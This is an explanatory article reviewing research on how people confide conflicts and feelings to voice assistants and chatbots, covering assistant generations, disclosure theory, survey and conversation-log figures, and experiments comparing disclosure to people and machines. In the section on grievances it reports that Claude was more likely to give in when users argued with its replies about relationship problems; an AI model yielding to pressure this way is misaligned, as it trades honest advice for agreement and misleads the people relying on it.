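# Confiding in voice assistants about conflict and emotion: what people disclose, why, and the risks

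## What does it mean to confide in a voice assistant?

A voice assistant is software that a person speaks to and that answers aloud, such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri or the spoken mode of OpenAI's ChatGPT. To confide in one is to tell it something personal, such as a fear or the details of a quarrel. People may do so while asking for something else. For example, a woman who has fallen out with her brother over their mother's care might ask the assistant how to word a message to him. If the first answer is too general to use, she might explain what he said on Sunday, then add that he has behaved this way since they were children, and then that she is frightened for her mother and has told nobody.

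What people's conversations are like when they confide in a voice assistant depends a good deal on which kind of assistant they have. How often they have these conversations is a separate question.

### Two generations of assistant

On the smart speakers of the 2010s, the exchange would have stopped at the first sentence, because those devices worked by command. The speaker waited for a wake word ("Alexa"), recorded what followed, turned it into text and tried to match it to one of a fixed set of requests, which engineers call intents, such as setting a timer, playing a song or switching off a lamp. If the software found a match, it filled in the details (ten minutes, the hall lamp) and carried out the request. A sentence about a brother matched none of these requests, so the speaker played a stock apology or, at best, a line written in advance for unhappy users. *A Systematic Review of Ethical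 Concerns with Voice Assistants* (Seymour, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) notes that people mostly used these devices to play music, look things up and control other gadgets. Google's *Gemini for Home* calls the company's first home assistant "a transactional tool, not a collaborative partner".

The second generation runs on a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, which composes each reply piece by piece as a plausible continuation of the conversation. It needs no list of permitted requests. Because the model's input includes the earlier turns, the woman's third sentence can build on her first. Some of these assistants still convert speech to text, pass the text to the model and read the reply aloud in a synthetic voice. Others take in and produce sound directly, so a shaky voice can in principle change the answer.

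By December 2026 Amazon, Apple and Google had all released an assistant of the second kind, but none had finished moving its users over. Amazon built its new version, Alexa+, on a large language model and opened it to all Canadians in June (Quintet, 2026, *Amazon Just Opened Alexa+ to All Canadians. Here’s What’s Changed*). By October, Amazon was including it free with every Prime membership, on Echo speakers and tablets, in the app and on the web (Hively, 2026, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*). Japan got only an early-access version, on October 29 (ケータイ Watch, 2026, *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料*). Amazon (2026) says that the new Alexa has hundreds of millions of users and that they talk to it two to three times more. Amazon's figure covers all conversations, including those about recipes, so it doesn't measure how often people confide in Alexa.

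Apple later released a new version of Siri, called Siri AI, with iOS 27 on September 14, 2026, and used Google's Gemini models in training it, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026). Siri AI can search the user's messages and emails, which might well include messages from the brother, according to Apple's June announcement, *WWDC26* (2026). It also has its own app that keeps past conversations, so the woman could pick up on Tuesday where she left off on Sunday. According to the announcement, Apple would limit the first release to English, exclude China for the time being and leave out iPhones and iPads in the European Union. Apple added more languages on October 26. iPhones older than the 15 Pro cannot run Siri AI.

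Google's change is the most drawn out. The company began removing its older Google Assistant from Android phones in September 2026 (Simons, 2026, *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini*). On home speakers and displays, the replacement, Gemini for Home, is optional until August 2, 2027, when Google will shut down the old assistant (Schenck, 2026, *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*). Once one person switches, everyone in the home has the new assistant (Google, *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*). Saying "Hey Google" then gets quick help, while "Hey Google, let's chat" opens Gemini Live, a mode for longer conversation (iPhone in Canada, 2025, *Gemini for Home Launches in the US; Canada Has to Wait*). On home devices, Gemini Live is only for paying subscribers (Diaz, 2026, *Got ideas?*).

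OpenAI added voice to ChatGPT's language model in 2023. It replaced no earlier OpenAI voice assistant, and people have used it for open conversation from the start.

The term "smart speaker" no longer shows which kind of system a person was talking to. It meant a command-based device in a 2019 study, but in a study from late 2026 it could mean that, a device from the newer generation, or, in some homes, both.

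### Disclosure and what comes back

Psychologists call what the woman did self-disclosure, which means voluntarily telling another party something about oneself. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (Cox, 2025), a short paper on conversational user interfaces (typed chatbots and voice assistants), counts sharing thoughts, feelings and opinions as self-disclosure. The breadth of self-disclosure is the number of subjects a person touches on, and its depth is how intimate each one gets. The woman's talk grows broader when she goes from her brother to her mother's health, and deeper when she goes from "we argued" to "I'm frightened". Emotional disclosure is the part that concerns feelings, so it includes "I felt about six years old" but not "He hung up on me", which states a fact.

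The definition fits a quarrel slightly badly, because half of what she tells is about her brother. He has not volunteered anything.

The best-known account of how disclosure relates to closeness is social penetration theory, published by the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor in 1973. As Seymour and Van Kleek (2021) summarise it in *Exploring Interactions Between Trust, Anthropomorphism, and Relationship Development in Voice Assistants*, a relationship develops through four stages, and the two people's conversations gain breadth and depth along the way. People who talk about jobs and holidays when they first meet may, as old friends, talk about debts or a troubled marriage. The process can also reverse, roughly as happens when friends drift apart. Researchers usually measure depth by having people rate how intimate topics are.

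The theory also holds that people weigh the possible benefits of disclosing (relief, support, a clearer head) against the risks at each step. Cox emphasizes the risks, specifically the reaction the speaker expects: the listener may judge, stereotype, or not want to hear it. On this view, confiding in an assistant carries different risks, because it has no mutual friends to gossip with and the speaker won't have to face it at family gatherings. Only measurement can show whether people actually weigh disclosure this way and tell a machine more as a result. Cox concedes that experiments on how human a chatbot should seem conflict with one another, and that not all of them describe their results in terms of risk.

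A harder problem for the theory is that it describes reciprocity between two people who both open up. In the narrow sense, reciprocity means answering a disclosure with one of similar intimacy, as when she admits that she is frightened and her friend admits to having felt the same when his father was ill. Designers can imitate this, and several of the experiments that Cox lists used chatbots that offered disclosures of their own. In the broad sense, reciprocity means having something at stake in the relationship. A friend who gives bad advice about the brother may lose her trust, and may have to live with the family row that follows. An assistant loses nothing, though the company that runs it has a different kind of stake, in her subscription and continued use.

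Seymour and Van Kleek wanted to know whether a questionnaire built for human relationships would work for voice assistants, at that time command-based ones such as Alexa and Google Assistant. They started with a scale based on Knapp's staircase model, which is related to social penetration theory and has people climb five steps from "initiating" to "bonding". They replaced "he" and "she" with "Alexa", and rewrote statements about what "we" do as statements about what "I" do. They then showed the questions to two pilot groups of 20 people and removed those that more than three quarters of the group called nonsensical, including questions about exchanging physical tokens of affection. The remaining 15 questions measure how far the user alone has moved up the steps. That may be all there is to measure, but a score does not mean what the same score would mean between two friends.

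An older idea is the parasocial relationship, a term Donald Horton and Richard Wohl coined for the one-sided bond that audiences form with performers who do not know they exist. Seymour and Van Kleek think it captures something about voice assistants, though it implies a degree of friendship that users often do not report. It also fits language models less well because the assistant, unlike a television presenter, can answer the woman's sentence about her brother.

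That answer may be enough to produce what psychologists of close relationships call perceived responsiveness, the sense that a listener understands, accepts and cares about what one has said. Because the concept describes the speaker's experience, a researcher can measure it by asking the woman a few questions, without taking a view on what happens inside the machine. Joseph Weizenbaum, who in the 1960s wrote ELIZA, a typed program that turned people's statements back into questions, remarked on "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding". The woman may therefore feel thoroughly understood without any reciprocity, by something that has no stake in her. Much of the disagreement over whether confiding in assistants does people good is about how much this lack of reciprocity matters.

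### Social habits and machines that use language

People feel understood by a voice assistant partly because they apply social rules to computers, even when they know they are dealing with a machine. Clifford Nass and colleagues found this in a line of experiments that began in the 1990s under the name "computers are social actors". As Seymour and Van Kleek recount, participants treated separate machines as a "self" and an "other" and applied gender stereotypes to them. In Nass's later work with Youngme Moon, people also carried over the habit of answering personal information with their own. The usual explanation is overlearning, meaning that people have practised conversation so long that a few cues, such as words, turn-taking and a voice, set off the routine before they consider whether it makes sense. This is different from believing that the machine is a person. It is also different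 from anthropomorphism in the designer's sense, where a company gives a product a name and a warm voice so that people will treat it as human. Seymour and Van Kleek caution that researchers have had trouble telling whether a behaviour reflects a growing relationship with the assistant or only the reflex that speech triggers.

### Four kinds of evidence

In a laboratory experiment, researchers randomly assign people to versions of a system that differ in one respect and compare what they disclose. Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference in disclosure to the feature they varied. Matthew Pickard and Catherine Roster, whose work Cox cites, compared a voice without a body, an animated figure and a human interviewer. Some experiments use the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person operates a system that participants believe is automatic. The setting is artificial, since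 the session may last only half an hour, the experimenter picks the questions, and participants don't have to go home afterwards to a family member they have just talked about.

Conversation logs, by contrast, record what people said in their own homes for their own reasons, and a company may hold millions of them. But a log ends when the conversation does, so it does not show whether the woman sent the message or how her brother took it. On a shared speaker, it may not even show who was talking. When a company analyses its own logs, it decides what to count, and outsiders can seldom repeat the analysis. When users donate their logs, the sample includes only people willing to share their conversations, who may well have less to hide than other users.

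Surveys are the only practical way to ask a whole population what it does and how it feels about it. Their results depend on respondents' memory and candour, and on the wording of the questions. "Emotional support" and "advice about a relationship" will draw different answers about the same conversation. Wienrich, Carolus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Effects of Perceived Friendship with Intelligent Voice Assistants on Usage Behavior*, also point out that people often treat a device socially without noticing, and deny it when a researcher asks them outright. A survey taken at one moment cannot show what caused what. If lonely people confide more, loneliness may have led them to confide, or confiding may have made them lonely.

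Wienrich and colleagues tried to cover some of these gaps by combining methods. They gave smart speakers to students who had never owned one and had them register the devices with email addresses made for the study, which let the researchers link each person's logs to a series of questionnaires. The study ran for nine months, but the published analysis covers only about the first four months, before the researchers began asking participants to try particular features. Of the 106 students who started, 85 supplied usable data. They were all aged 17 to 23, and 70 were women. The study was carefully designed, but we can learn little from it about people in very different circumstances, such as a retired man living alone.

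Randomized trials over weeks come closest to showing what confiding does to people. Researchers assign some participants to use an assistant regularly and others to use it differently or not at all, and measure loneliness, mood or dependence before and after. These trials can show whether the assistant caused a change, and can catch effects too slow for a laboratory study. They can also mislead, because people told to talk to a chatbot every day differ from people who turn to one on their own at two in the morning. Most trials are also far too small to detect rare harms, which matters for emotional overreliance, where turning to an AI for comfort becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's own judgment. And because a trial measures only the people who enrol, it can't show what happened to the brother unless he is recruited too.

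Most of the recent evidence, of all four kinds, comes from typed chat with general chatbots such as ChatGPT and with companion apps, which companies sell for friendship or romance. Much of the research on voice is older. Seymour and colleagues reviewed 117 papers on ethical concerns with voice assistants, which they sampled in autumn 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. Of the 85 papers with identifiable participants, 94% drew them wholly or mostly from North America and Europe. The older voice research covers devices that could not hold a conversation, and the recent research covers conversations that people mostly typed, so neither fully fits the woman in the kitchen. She cannot reread a sentence and delete it before it goes, her husband may be in the next room, and the assistant replies aloud. Each of these could make her willing to tell it more or less. Results from typed chat give some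 reason to expect the same of speech, but they need to be checked there.

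## How many people bring conflicts and feelings to an assistant, and what do they say?

In American surveys from 2026, about one in eight to one in four adults report confiding in a chatbot or asking it something personal. Relationships make up a much smaller share of conversations, from under 1% on Anthropic's Claude to about 7% on ChatGPT, because the same people also ask for recipes and help with spreadsheets. The published survey figures don't separate typing from speaking, and the conversation counts come from general chatbots that people mostly type to. There seems to be no comparable published count for Alexa, Siri or Google's assistants.

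### Counting people

One in five Americans aged 18 to 29 has used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people’s relationships* (2026). The article also cites YouGov polling in which 13% of US adults had told a chatbot a secret or problem that they had told no human, and 23% of those under 30 had confided in a chatbot before telling a person.

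The highest American figure comes from a May 2026 YouGov survey for The Washington Post and Elon University, in which 27% said they went to chatbots with personal, emotional or social questions, with little difference by race, sex or education (김, *"사람보다 네가 더 좋아"…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대*, 2026). The 27% may describe only regular AI users, because YouGov interviewed 4,000 adults and then picked a representative sample of 1,000 who used AI regularly. If so, the share of all adults is lower. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Elon's own report on its May polling, Rainie and Anderson (2026) found that 65% of adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. If those adults are the regular users, 27% of them would be about 18% of all adults.

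Pew found a smaller share of US adults using chatbots, 49%, up from 33% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). Elon's figure for use in a single week is higher, at 65%, even though weekly users should be only some of all users. The two organisations asked different questions and find respondents differently. Pew generally recruits its panel by random sampling, while people sign up for YouGov's themselves and may well be keener on technology. With Pew's base, the 27% would be about 13% of all adults.

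Much of the remaining spread comes from how the survey questions were worded. A "social question" could be how to turn down a wedding invitation politely, which many people would ask a chatbot without feeling they had confided anything. YouGov's 13% includes only people who had told a chatbot something they had kept from everyone else. Pew's question falls somewhere between these, and its one in five covers only young adults.

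All of these figures could be too low, because some people won't admit to confiding in a chatbot and others don't realise they do it. People tend to under-report habits that others disapprove of, and *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) found that more Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental health support than think they help. Young adults confide more than older adults, but they are also the age group most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for them personally, according to *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026). *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) collected 140,000 prompts from 52 people who donated their chatbot histories, and looked for subjective personal questions, such as whether a relationship was right for them. The participants were often unaware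 of how much they relied on a model for such questions, and were unhappy about it when they saw the analysis.

Surveys of young people outside the United States give much higher numbers. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. According to a November 2026 report by 404 Media, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. The 68% may include people who only asked for practical advice, such as which university to apply to, so it doesn't measure how many confide in AI.

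In South Korea, the recruitment platform Jinhaksa Catch surveyed 1,110 Generation Z jobseekers in August 2026. According to 김, 70% had told a generative AI about their worries or private feelings, and 76% of those had acted on its advice. When asked whom they turn to first with a worry, 31% chose a friend, 26% AI, 18% family and 13% a partner. The respondents were young jobseekers, who have plenty to worry about, and the question was broad, so the survey doesn't show that Koreans confide in AI three or four times as often as Americans.

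### Counting conversations

According to internal OpenAI documents that The New York Times reported on in November 2026, about 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, and nearly half of those concern relationships with other people. Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026) gives the same figures. Relationship advice would then make up about 7% of all conversations. OpenAI's published 2025 study of more than 1.1 million conversations found a far lower share, with only 1.9% of messages discussing relationships or personal reflection, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues note in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026).

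One of these numbers is a share of messages and the other a share of conversations, so the near-fourfold difference between them, about a year apart, may not reflect a rise of that size. If someone sends twenty messages planning a holiday and one asking whether to invite her sister, a count by conversation might put the whole exchange under life advice, while a count by message would put only one of the twenty-one there. A long talk about a divorce has the opposite effect, since it adds many messages but only one conversation. The 2025 study also had a separate category for practical guidance, which made up 28.8% of use, and some questions about what to do may have been counted there. Without OpenAI's definition of life advice, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the difference comes from the categories.

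Some of the rise is probably real. Cheng and colleagues applied the same definitions to 68,000 prompts from two public collections. They found that people's reliance on models for subjective personal questions increased between 2023 and 2026, and that younger users relied on them more.

Anthropic's count for its chatbot is lower again. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. A Claude model then picked out those in which people asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives, typically in questions beginning "Should I" or "What do I do about". It found 37,657, or roughly 6%. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of these and careers for 26%. Relationships came third at 12%, just ahead of personal finance. That is about 4,500 conversations about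 relationships, or 0.7% of the 639,000.

The share for relationships is about ten times higher on ChatGPT than on Claude. This is probably partly because people use Claude heavily for programming. Anthropic's definition is also strict and excludes requests for information or general opinions, so "Why do brothers stop speaking to each other?" would not count even if the person asking had just been through it. Each conversation is also counted only under its most prominent topic, and parenting is a separate category. A mother's question about how to handle her teenage son's rage would therefore be counted under parenting.

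Neither company's figure shows how many people ever confide. If a fifth of users did so in one conversation out of ten, only 2% of all conversations would be personal, and a survey asking people for their main use would miss nearly all the users who confide. Of the 625 active ChatGPT users whom Zhao and colleagues studied, 84.4% named productivity as their most frequent use, but they could still confide occasionally.

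### Three hundred people's ChatGPT histories

Researchers need a person's whole chat history to see how confiding fits into the rest of what that person does with a chatbot. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected 300 of these histories. They recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and accepted only ChatGPT users with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Participants used their right of access under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, to request their records from OpenAI, and then donated them. They received $2 for a survey, $5 for the conversations and small extra payments for other files. The donated records contain 138,231 conversations and about 825,000 turns, each made up of one message and its reply. They run from December 2022 to January 2026, but the analysis stops at October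 2025 and uses nearly 135,000 conversations.

People who donate old records created them without knowing that researchers would read them, which is an advantage over collections whose users agree beforehand to be observed. But the 300 participants do not represent ChatGPT's users or the public. The entry rule excluded casual users. Men made up 61% of the sample, only four people were 65 or older, and all the participants lived in the United States, Germany, Italy, Spain or France. Heavy use probably raises the disclosure figures, while the reluctance of people with secrets to donate lowers them, and there is no way to tell which effect is larger. Karnam and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as signs of a trend, not as precise measurements.

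There were too many conversations to read, so the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label them. It wrote a short description of each conversation's topic. Software and then two of the researchers grouped these descriptions into 40 subjects. GPT-4o also labeled each turn separately by the role the user gave ChatGPT. An advisor has higher standing and offers expertise, an assistant carries out instructions, and a companion talks on roughly equal terms, socially or with empathy. To identify personal data, the researchers gave the model only the users' messages.

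To check the labels, the researchers annotated 50 conversations (262 turns) by hand. GPT-4o matched them on 70% of topics, 72% of roles and 79% of judgments about personal data, and averaged 76.8% across all six tasks. Karnam and colleagues note that the human annotators also disagreed at times, and conclude that the task was almost as hard for people as for the model. That conclusion is a bit generous to the model, because they measured human agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Their kappa of 78% for roles therefore means that the annotators gave the same answer more than 78% of the time.

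The most common topics were health (10.1% of conversations), finance (9.4%), roleplay (6.4%) and mental health (5.7%). The researchers read the opening messages of 50 random conversations on each topic. Those under mental health included requests for emotional support, relationship advice and ways of coping with anxiety or depression. A quarrel with a husband could therefore count as mental health in this study and as relationships in Anthropic's. The share of conversations about mental health was 19% higher with GPT-4o than with the older GPT-3.5, and the share about health was 33% higher. Roleplay's share nearly tripled, while programming's fell by half. Individual users also spread their conversations over more subjects as time went on.

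ChatGPT was an advisor in 47.6% of turns, an assistant in 38.1% and a companion in 14.2%. The companion share is uncertain because the model that labelled the roles got 28% of them wrong in the check, about twice the companion share itself. Companion conversations also don't always involve confiding. Roleplay, in which users may reveal nothing about themselves, made up 43.3% of them, and mental health came second at 24.3%. People who wanted advice mostly asked about health and finance, and the most common task for ChatGPT as an assistant was drafting emails.

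Companion use grew after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. About 40% of participants had at least one companion turn that month, and nearly 70% did by mid-2025. But companion turns rose only from 5.7% to 9.1% of the average participant's total. Because 9.1% is well below the overall share of 14.2%, a minority of people must account for a large part of the companion talk.

Participants revealed personal data in 35% of conversations and 22% of turns. They did so most often when ChatGPT acted as a companion, in more than 35% of turns, compared with 18% to 20% when it acted as an advisor or assistant. More than half of the conversations about mental health contained personal data, as did 51% of those about health. The share was also above half for job searches and email drafting, where people have to supply names and background to get useful help.

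The most common kinds of personal data were locations (12.9%), information about family and friends (12.8%), health (11.7%), business matters (11.5%) and personal views and feelings (10.7%). Karnam and colleagues give these as shares of conversation turns, but they make more sense as shares of the turns that contained personal data, because otherwise those turns would contain nearly three kinds each on average. Either way, people shared information about their families and friends slightly more often than their own views and feelings.

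The share of participants who disclosed something personal rose from 60–70% early in the records to over 90% later, and each person disclosed more kinds of data. This may show growing trust, as the researchers suggest, but it may also be partly because people were using ChatGPT for more things and so had more occasions to mention themselves.

The study also found that ChatGPT behaved in human-like ways, such as using the first person or expressing feelings, in 47.1% of its messages. The rate doubled from about 30% in mid-2024 to about 60% at the end of the study period, while users' behaviour hardly changed. The study classed 22.5% of users' messages as treating ChatGPT as human, but its measure counts the word "you", which is hard to avoid when addressing anything. Users disclosed personal data in 26% of turns where ChatGPT behaved in a human-like way and 20% of turns where it did not.

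ChatGPT also ended more of its replies with a question or a suggestion. Users followed these in 18.3% of turns and ignored them in 24.6%, and the remaining turns had none. Before GPT-4o, about 11% of conversations contained a suggestion that the user followed, and afterwards almost half did. Users followed suggestions most often in companion conversations (42.3%, compared with 25.3% of advisor conversations). About 60% of the conversations in which users followed a suggestion contained personal data, compared with roughly 40% of those in which they only turned suggestions down. The follow-up questions may have prompted users to share these details, but long conversations also give people more chances to do both, so the two would tend to occur together anyway.

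### Spoken conversations

The most direct evidence on voice assistants comes from Karnam and colleagues, who compared turns in which people used ChatGPT's audio with all other turns, which were mostly typed. ChatGPT was a companion in 35.2% of the audio turns and 13.7% of the others. They think speech probably makes it easier to treat ChatGPT as a social partner.

That could be right, but the comparison can't establish it, because participants chose when to speak. Someone may open the voice mode on a walk because she already wants company. People also have good reasons to type emails, code and translations, and this work lowers the companion share of typed turns without making typing any less intimate. Timing may also play a part, because companion use rose after May 2024. If most of the audio turns date from after then, the comparison is partly between later and earlier conversations.

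The labels may have widened the gap between speech and typing, because transcribed speech is full of greetings and hesitations that GPT-4o may have labelled as companionship. Random labelling errors would only have blurred the gap. With companion turns at 14.2% overall, the two percentages also imply that only 2 or 3 turns in every hundred were spoken, so a few talkative people could have produced much of the result. The gap is also about roles, so a spoken roleplay counts towards it as much as a spoken confession. To isolate the effect of voice, researchers would have to randomly assign people to speak or type.

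Research on smart speakers offers even less evidence. The main published analysis of logs, by Tawfiq Ammari and colleagues, covers more than 250,000 commands to command-based speakers. Besides making practical requests, people asked for jokes and bedtime stories, which Völkel, Buschek and colleagues describe as more social requests in *Eliciting and Analysing Users' Envisioned Dialogues with Perfect Voice Assistants* (2021). Wienrich and colleagues linked students' speaker logs to questionnaires, but they measured how much the students used the device, not what they confided to it.

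To avoid the limits of real devices, Völkel and colleagues ask people to imagine a perfect voice assistant. In their online survey, 205 native speakers of British English, nearly all of whom had used a real assistant, wrote both sides of a conversation with one that had no technical limitations. The researchers supplied eight situations based on Ammari's logs, such as finding film times, choosing music while cooking and packing for Italy. Most participants wrote conversations that went beyond commands, with an assistant that took the initiative and knew things about the user. They disagreed about whether it should joke or have opinions, and their personalities explained little of the difference.

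None of the eight situations involved a quarrel or a painful feeling. The closest were a person who couldn't sleep and another whose loud music might bother the neighbours. Participants could also invent a ninth situation. The study shows that people wanted more conversation than the smart speakers of 2021 could offer, but it can't show that they wanted to confide. Writing a scene for an imaginary machine is also very different from speaking to a real one.

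### Conflicts, fears and grievances

People bring roughly three kinds of concern: conflicts they want to handle, fears about what may happen, and grievances they want someone to hear. No published count uses these groups, and they overlap. The woman who has fallen out with her brother, for example, brings all three in one conversation. The examples below come from general chatbots, and the people in them typed, where the sources say how they communicated.

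People in conflicts tend to ask what to say or how to read what someone else said. Anthropic reports that one person asked Claude whether their text messages came across as anxious and clingy, and that others asked how to approach someone they were attracted to. Keven Cotton, who works for a theatre company in Washington, told reporters that ChatGPT helped him see how he and his wife might have misread each other in a disagreement, according to The Next Web. Cotton had already been in therapy, which he credited with teaching him not to use the chatbot for validation.

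Fears are harder to count because people often express them as factual questions. Anthropic found people asking Claude about medication doses, infant care, immigration routes and credit card debt. Some users told Claude they had come to it because they could not find or afford a professional. A father who asks whether a dose was too high wants information, but he may also be terrified. A classifier that sorts conversations by main topic will file his under health, so counts of "emotional" conversations probably miss many frightened people.

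People may complain to an assistant without asking it anything. The Next Web reports that the writer Lindsey Hall discovered her boyfriend had been venting to ChatGPT about their relationship and had written that he was not proud of her. People who brought relationship problems to Claude sometimes gave it what Anthropic calls "a flood of one-sided detail". They argued with its replies in 21% of these conversations, compared with an average of 15% on other subjects, and Claude was more likely to give in to them when they did.

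Some people just want company and have no dispute or particular worry. According to 김, one respondent to the Washington Post survey said AI helped them endure lonely moments, and others called it a friend.

Researchers can seldom tell whether people confided only in the chatbot. In Anthropic's sample, 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned another source of support, such as family, friends, a professional or something online. The rest may have had no other support, or may not have mentioned it.

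## Do people tell a machine more than a person, and does speaking aloud change what they say?

The woman who has fallen out with her brother may tell her assistant more than she would tell a friend, because she doesn't fear its opinion of her. Or she may tell it less, because it can't care about her and people tend to confide in the hope that somebody will. Social penetration theory alone doesn't predict which of them she would tell more, because a machine removes some of the risks of disclosing and some of the benefits.

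Evidence that people tell a machine more than a person predates voice assistants. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) cites a meta-analysis by Weisband and Kiesler, which found that people disclosed more when a computer administered the questions than when researchers used traditional methods. The effect was strongest for illegal, unethical or stigmatised behaviour. Weisband and Kiesler attributed it partly to the impression that answers "disappear" into the computer. In a study by Turner and colleagues, people interviewed face to face answered more honestly when they wrote their answers down and sealed them in an envelope, even though they knew someone would read them later. People seem to mind most when a listener can judge them on the spot.

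Some people also believe that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans, a rule of thumb that S. Shyam Sundar and Jinyoung Kim call the machine heuristic. Cox reports their finding that people who held this belief more strongly were more likely to give personal information to a conversational interface. It is reasonable to trust a machine not to gossip, but the company behind an assistant may store what people say to it.

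### Believing that nobody is watching

Gratch and colleagues tested how much fear of judgment matters by changing what people believed about a listener that looked and sounded the same to everyone. They recruited 239 adults through Craigslist for a spoken health-screening interview with an animated woman on a screen. According to USC Today, the University of Southern California's news site, the figure, called Ellie, asked people where they came from, nodded as they talked and said things like "I'm sorry to hear that".

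The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that artificial intelligence ran the figure. They told the rest that the figure was like a puppet, and that a colleague in another room would see and hear them and choose its replies. In each group, software actually ran some of the interviews and a hidden person ran the others.

Participants who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves and scored lower on impression management, the effort people make to look good. Whether software or a person was really in control made no difference to either score. One participant complained to the researchers about the people watching: "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

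This supports the idea that fear of judgment holds people back, but the comparison put the human listener at a disadvantage. A colleague who watches on a screen and can answer only with recorded phrases can judge the speaker but can do little to comfort her, while the woman's friend can do both. The two scores also measure how people felt about disclosing, so they don't show that anyone revealed more.

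Only 154 participants remained in the analysis. The researchers dropped sessions in which the software failed or the hidden operator learned which story the participant had heard. They also dropped everyone who afterwards gave the wrong answer about who had been in control, which by subtraction was at least 55 people, nearly a quarter of those recruited. People who disbelieve an experimenter may well differ from people who don't, so the two remaining groups may have been less alike than random assignment would have made them.

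A newer study of a chatbot found the opposite. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports that people disclosed more, and found the conversation more supportive, when researchers led them to believe the chatbot was a person. The results may differ because these participants thought they were talking with a person, while many of Ellie's participants thought a stranger was watching them.

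Pickard and Roster's 2020 study came closer to testing a smart speaker because one of its three interviewers was a voice without a body. According to Cox, people were more likely to disclose shame to that voice than to an animated figure or a human interviewer. If only the absence of a human mattered, people should have been just as likely to disclose shame to the animated figure, which was also a machine. Seeing a face may have brought back some of the discomfort of talking to a person.

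Cox lists other findings that support this. Wang and colleagues found that people were more willing to disclose to something described as an "algorithm" than to a person or an AI assistant. People may also feel more judged by a chatbot that accurately recalls what they said before. In Cox's own work, some people who talked to a chatbot with no memory between sessions said they hadn't felt judged, and one compared it to journaling with prompts. If these results carry over to voice assistants, a friendly persona and a memory of past conversations could make people less willing to confide in an assistant, even if those features make it more useful.

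### A person, a robot and a smart speaker

The best evidence that people say more to a person comes from three experiments at the University of Glasgow, reported in *Tell me more! Assessing interactions with social robots from speech* (Laban, George and colleagues, 2020). Every participant answered questions from a man, a small humanoid robot called NAO and a Google Nest Mini smart speaker, in random order. The man was Guy Laban, who also operated both machines from outside the room by pressing buttons. Participants believed that the machines ran on their own and that nobody was actively listening. All three listeners followed the same script, and Laban kept quiet while people answered him.

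The first experiment asked students about their assessments, their money and the balance between university and the rest of life. The second covered work, money, social life, family, romance and hobbies. The third moved on to close relationships and to physical and mental health, along with work and spare time. The researchers counted the words in each disclosure, and the averages were:

| Experiment | Participants | To the man | To the robot | To the speaker |
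|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 132 | 97 | 90 |
| 2 | 27 | 89 | 46 | 47 |
| 3 | 61 | 127 | 86 | 85 |

The differences in the first experiment could be due to chance. In the other two, people said significantly more to the man than to either machine, and about the same amount to the robot as to the speaker. They seemed to be aware that they told the man more. When they rated how much they had disclosed to each listener on a scale from 1 to 7, the man's average was the highest and the speaker's the lowest in every experiment (3.6 and 3.0 in the largest).

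Participants also rated how well each listener could sense and feel. They rated the man far above both machines, and the robot above the speaker all three times. If people talked more to listeners they thought could feel more, the robot should have drawn longer answers than the speaker, but it didn't. This casts doubt on the idea that people hold back from machines because machines can't care.

Politeness may explain the gap as well as caring does. When a man asks about your hobbies and waits for an answer, a one-line reply feels rude, but few people worry about being rude to a smart speaker. People can also say forty more words about their hobbies without revealing anything intimate.

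Chiang, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics*, used the same data to check whether people had told the three listeners different things. Software sorted the answers from each experiment into three themes, and no theme came up significantly more often with one listener than with another.

The experiments' design almost guaranteed this result. Laban's team assigned the questions to the listeners at random, and the themes largely followed the questions. In the first experiment, the software found themes of money, university-life balance and poor feedback from lecturers, which match the three topics in the script. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed questions may have limited what people talked about.

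The researchers also compared the wording of the answers. Two of their three methods scored answers to different listeners as very similar, while the third gave scores below their cut-off. Such methods mostly measure whether two texts discuss the same things in similar words. "My sister and I talk most days" and "My sister and I haven't talked since the funeral" would probably score as similar, though only the second reveals much that is personal.

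### Why the experiments disagree

*Digital Confessions* (Croes, Antheunis and colleagues, 2024) reports a third result. In this study, 286 people disclosed to either a person or a chatbot, which showed either high or low empathy, and they rated their disclosures as equally intimate with either listener. Participants feared judgment less with the chatbot but trusted the person more.

The feeling of anonymity, rather than fear or trust, directly predicted how intimate the disclosures were. The data therefore don't quite support the idea that both expectations are right and cancel out. People can also feel anonymous with another person, such as a stranger on a train.

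The studies probably disagree partly because they covered different topics. Pickard and Roster looked at shame, and Weisband and Kiesler found the largest effects for stigmatised behaviour, while Laban's team asked mostly about everyday life. Few people fear being judged for how they spend their spare time, so a machine that can't judge them gives them little extra reason to open up, while politeness still leads them to give a human listener longer answers. A direct test would ask people about both shameful and ordinary topics with each kind of listener.

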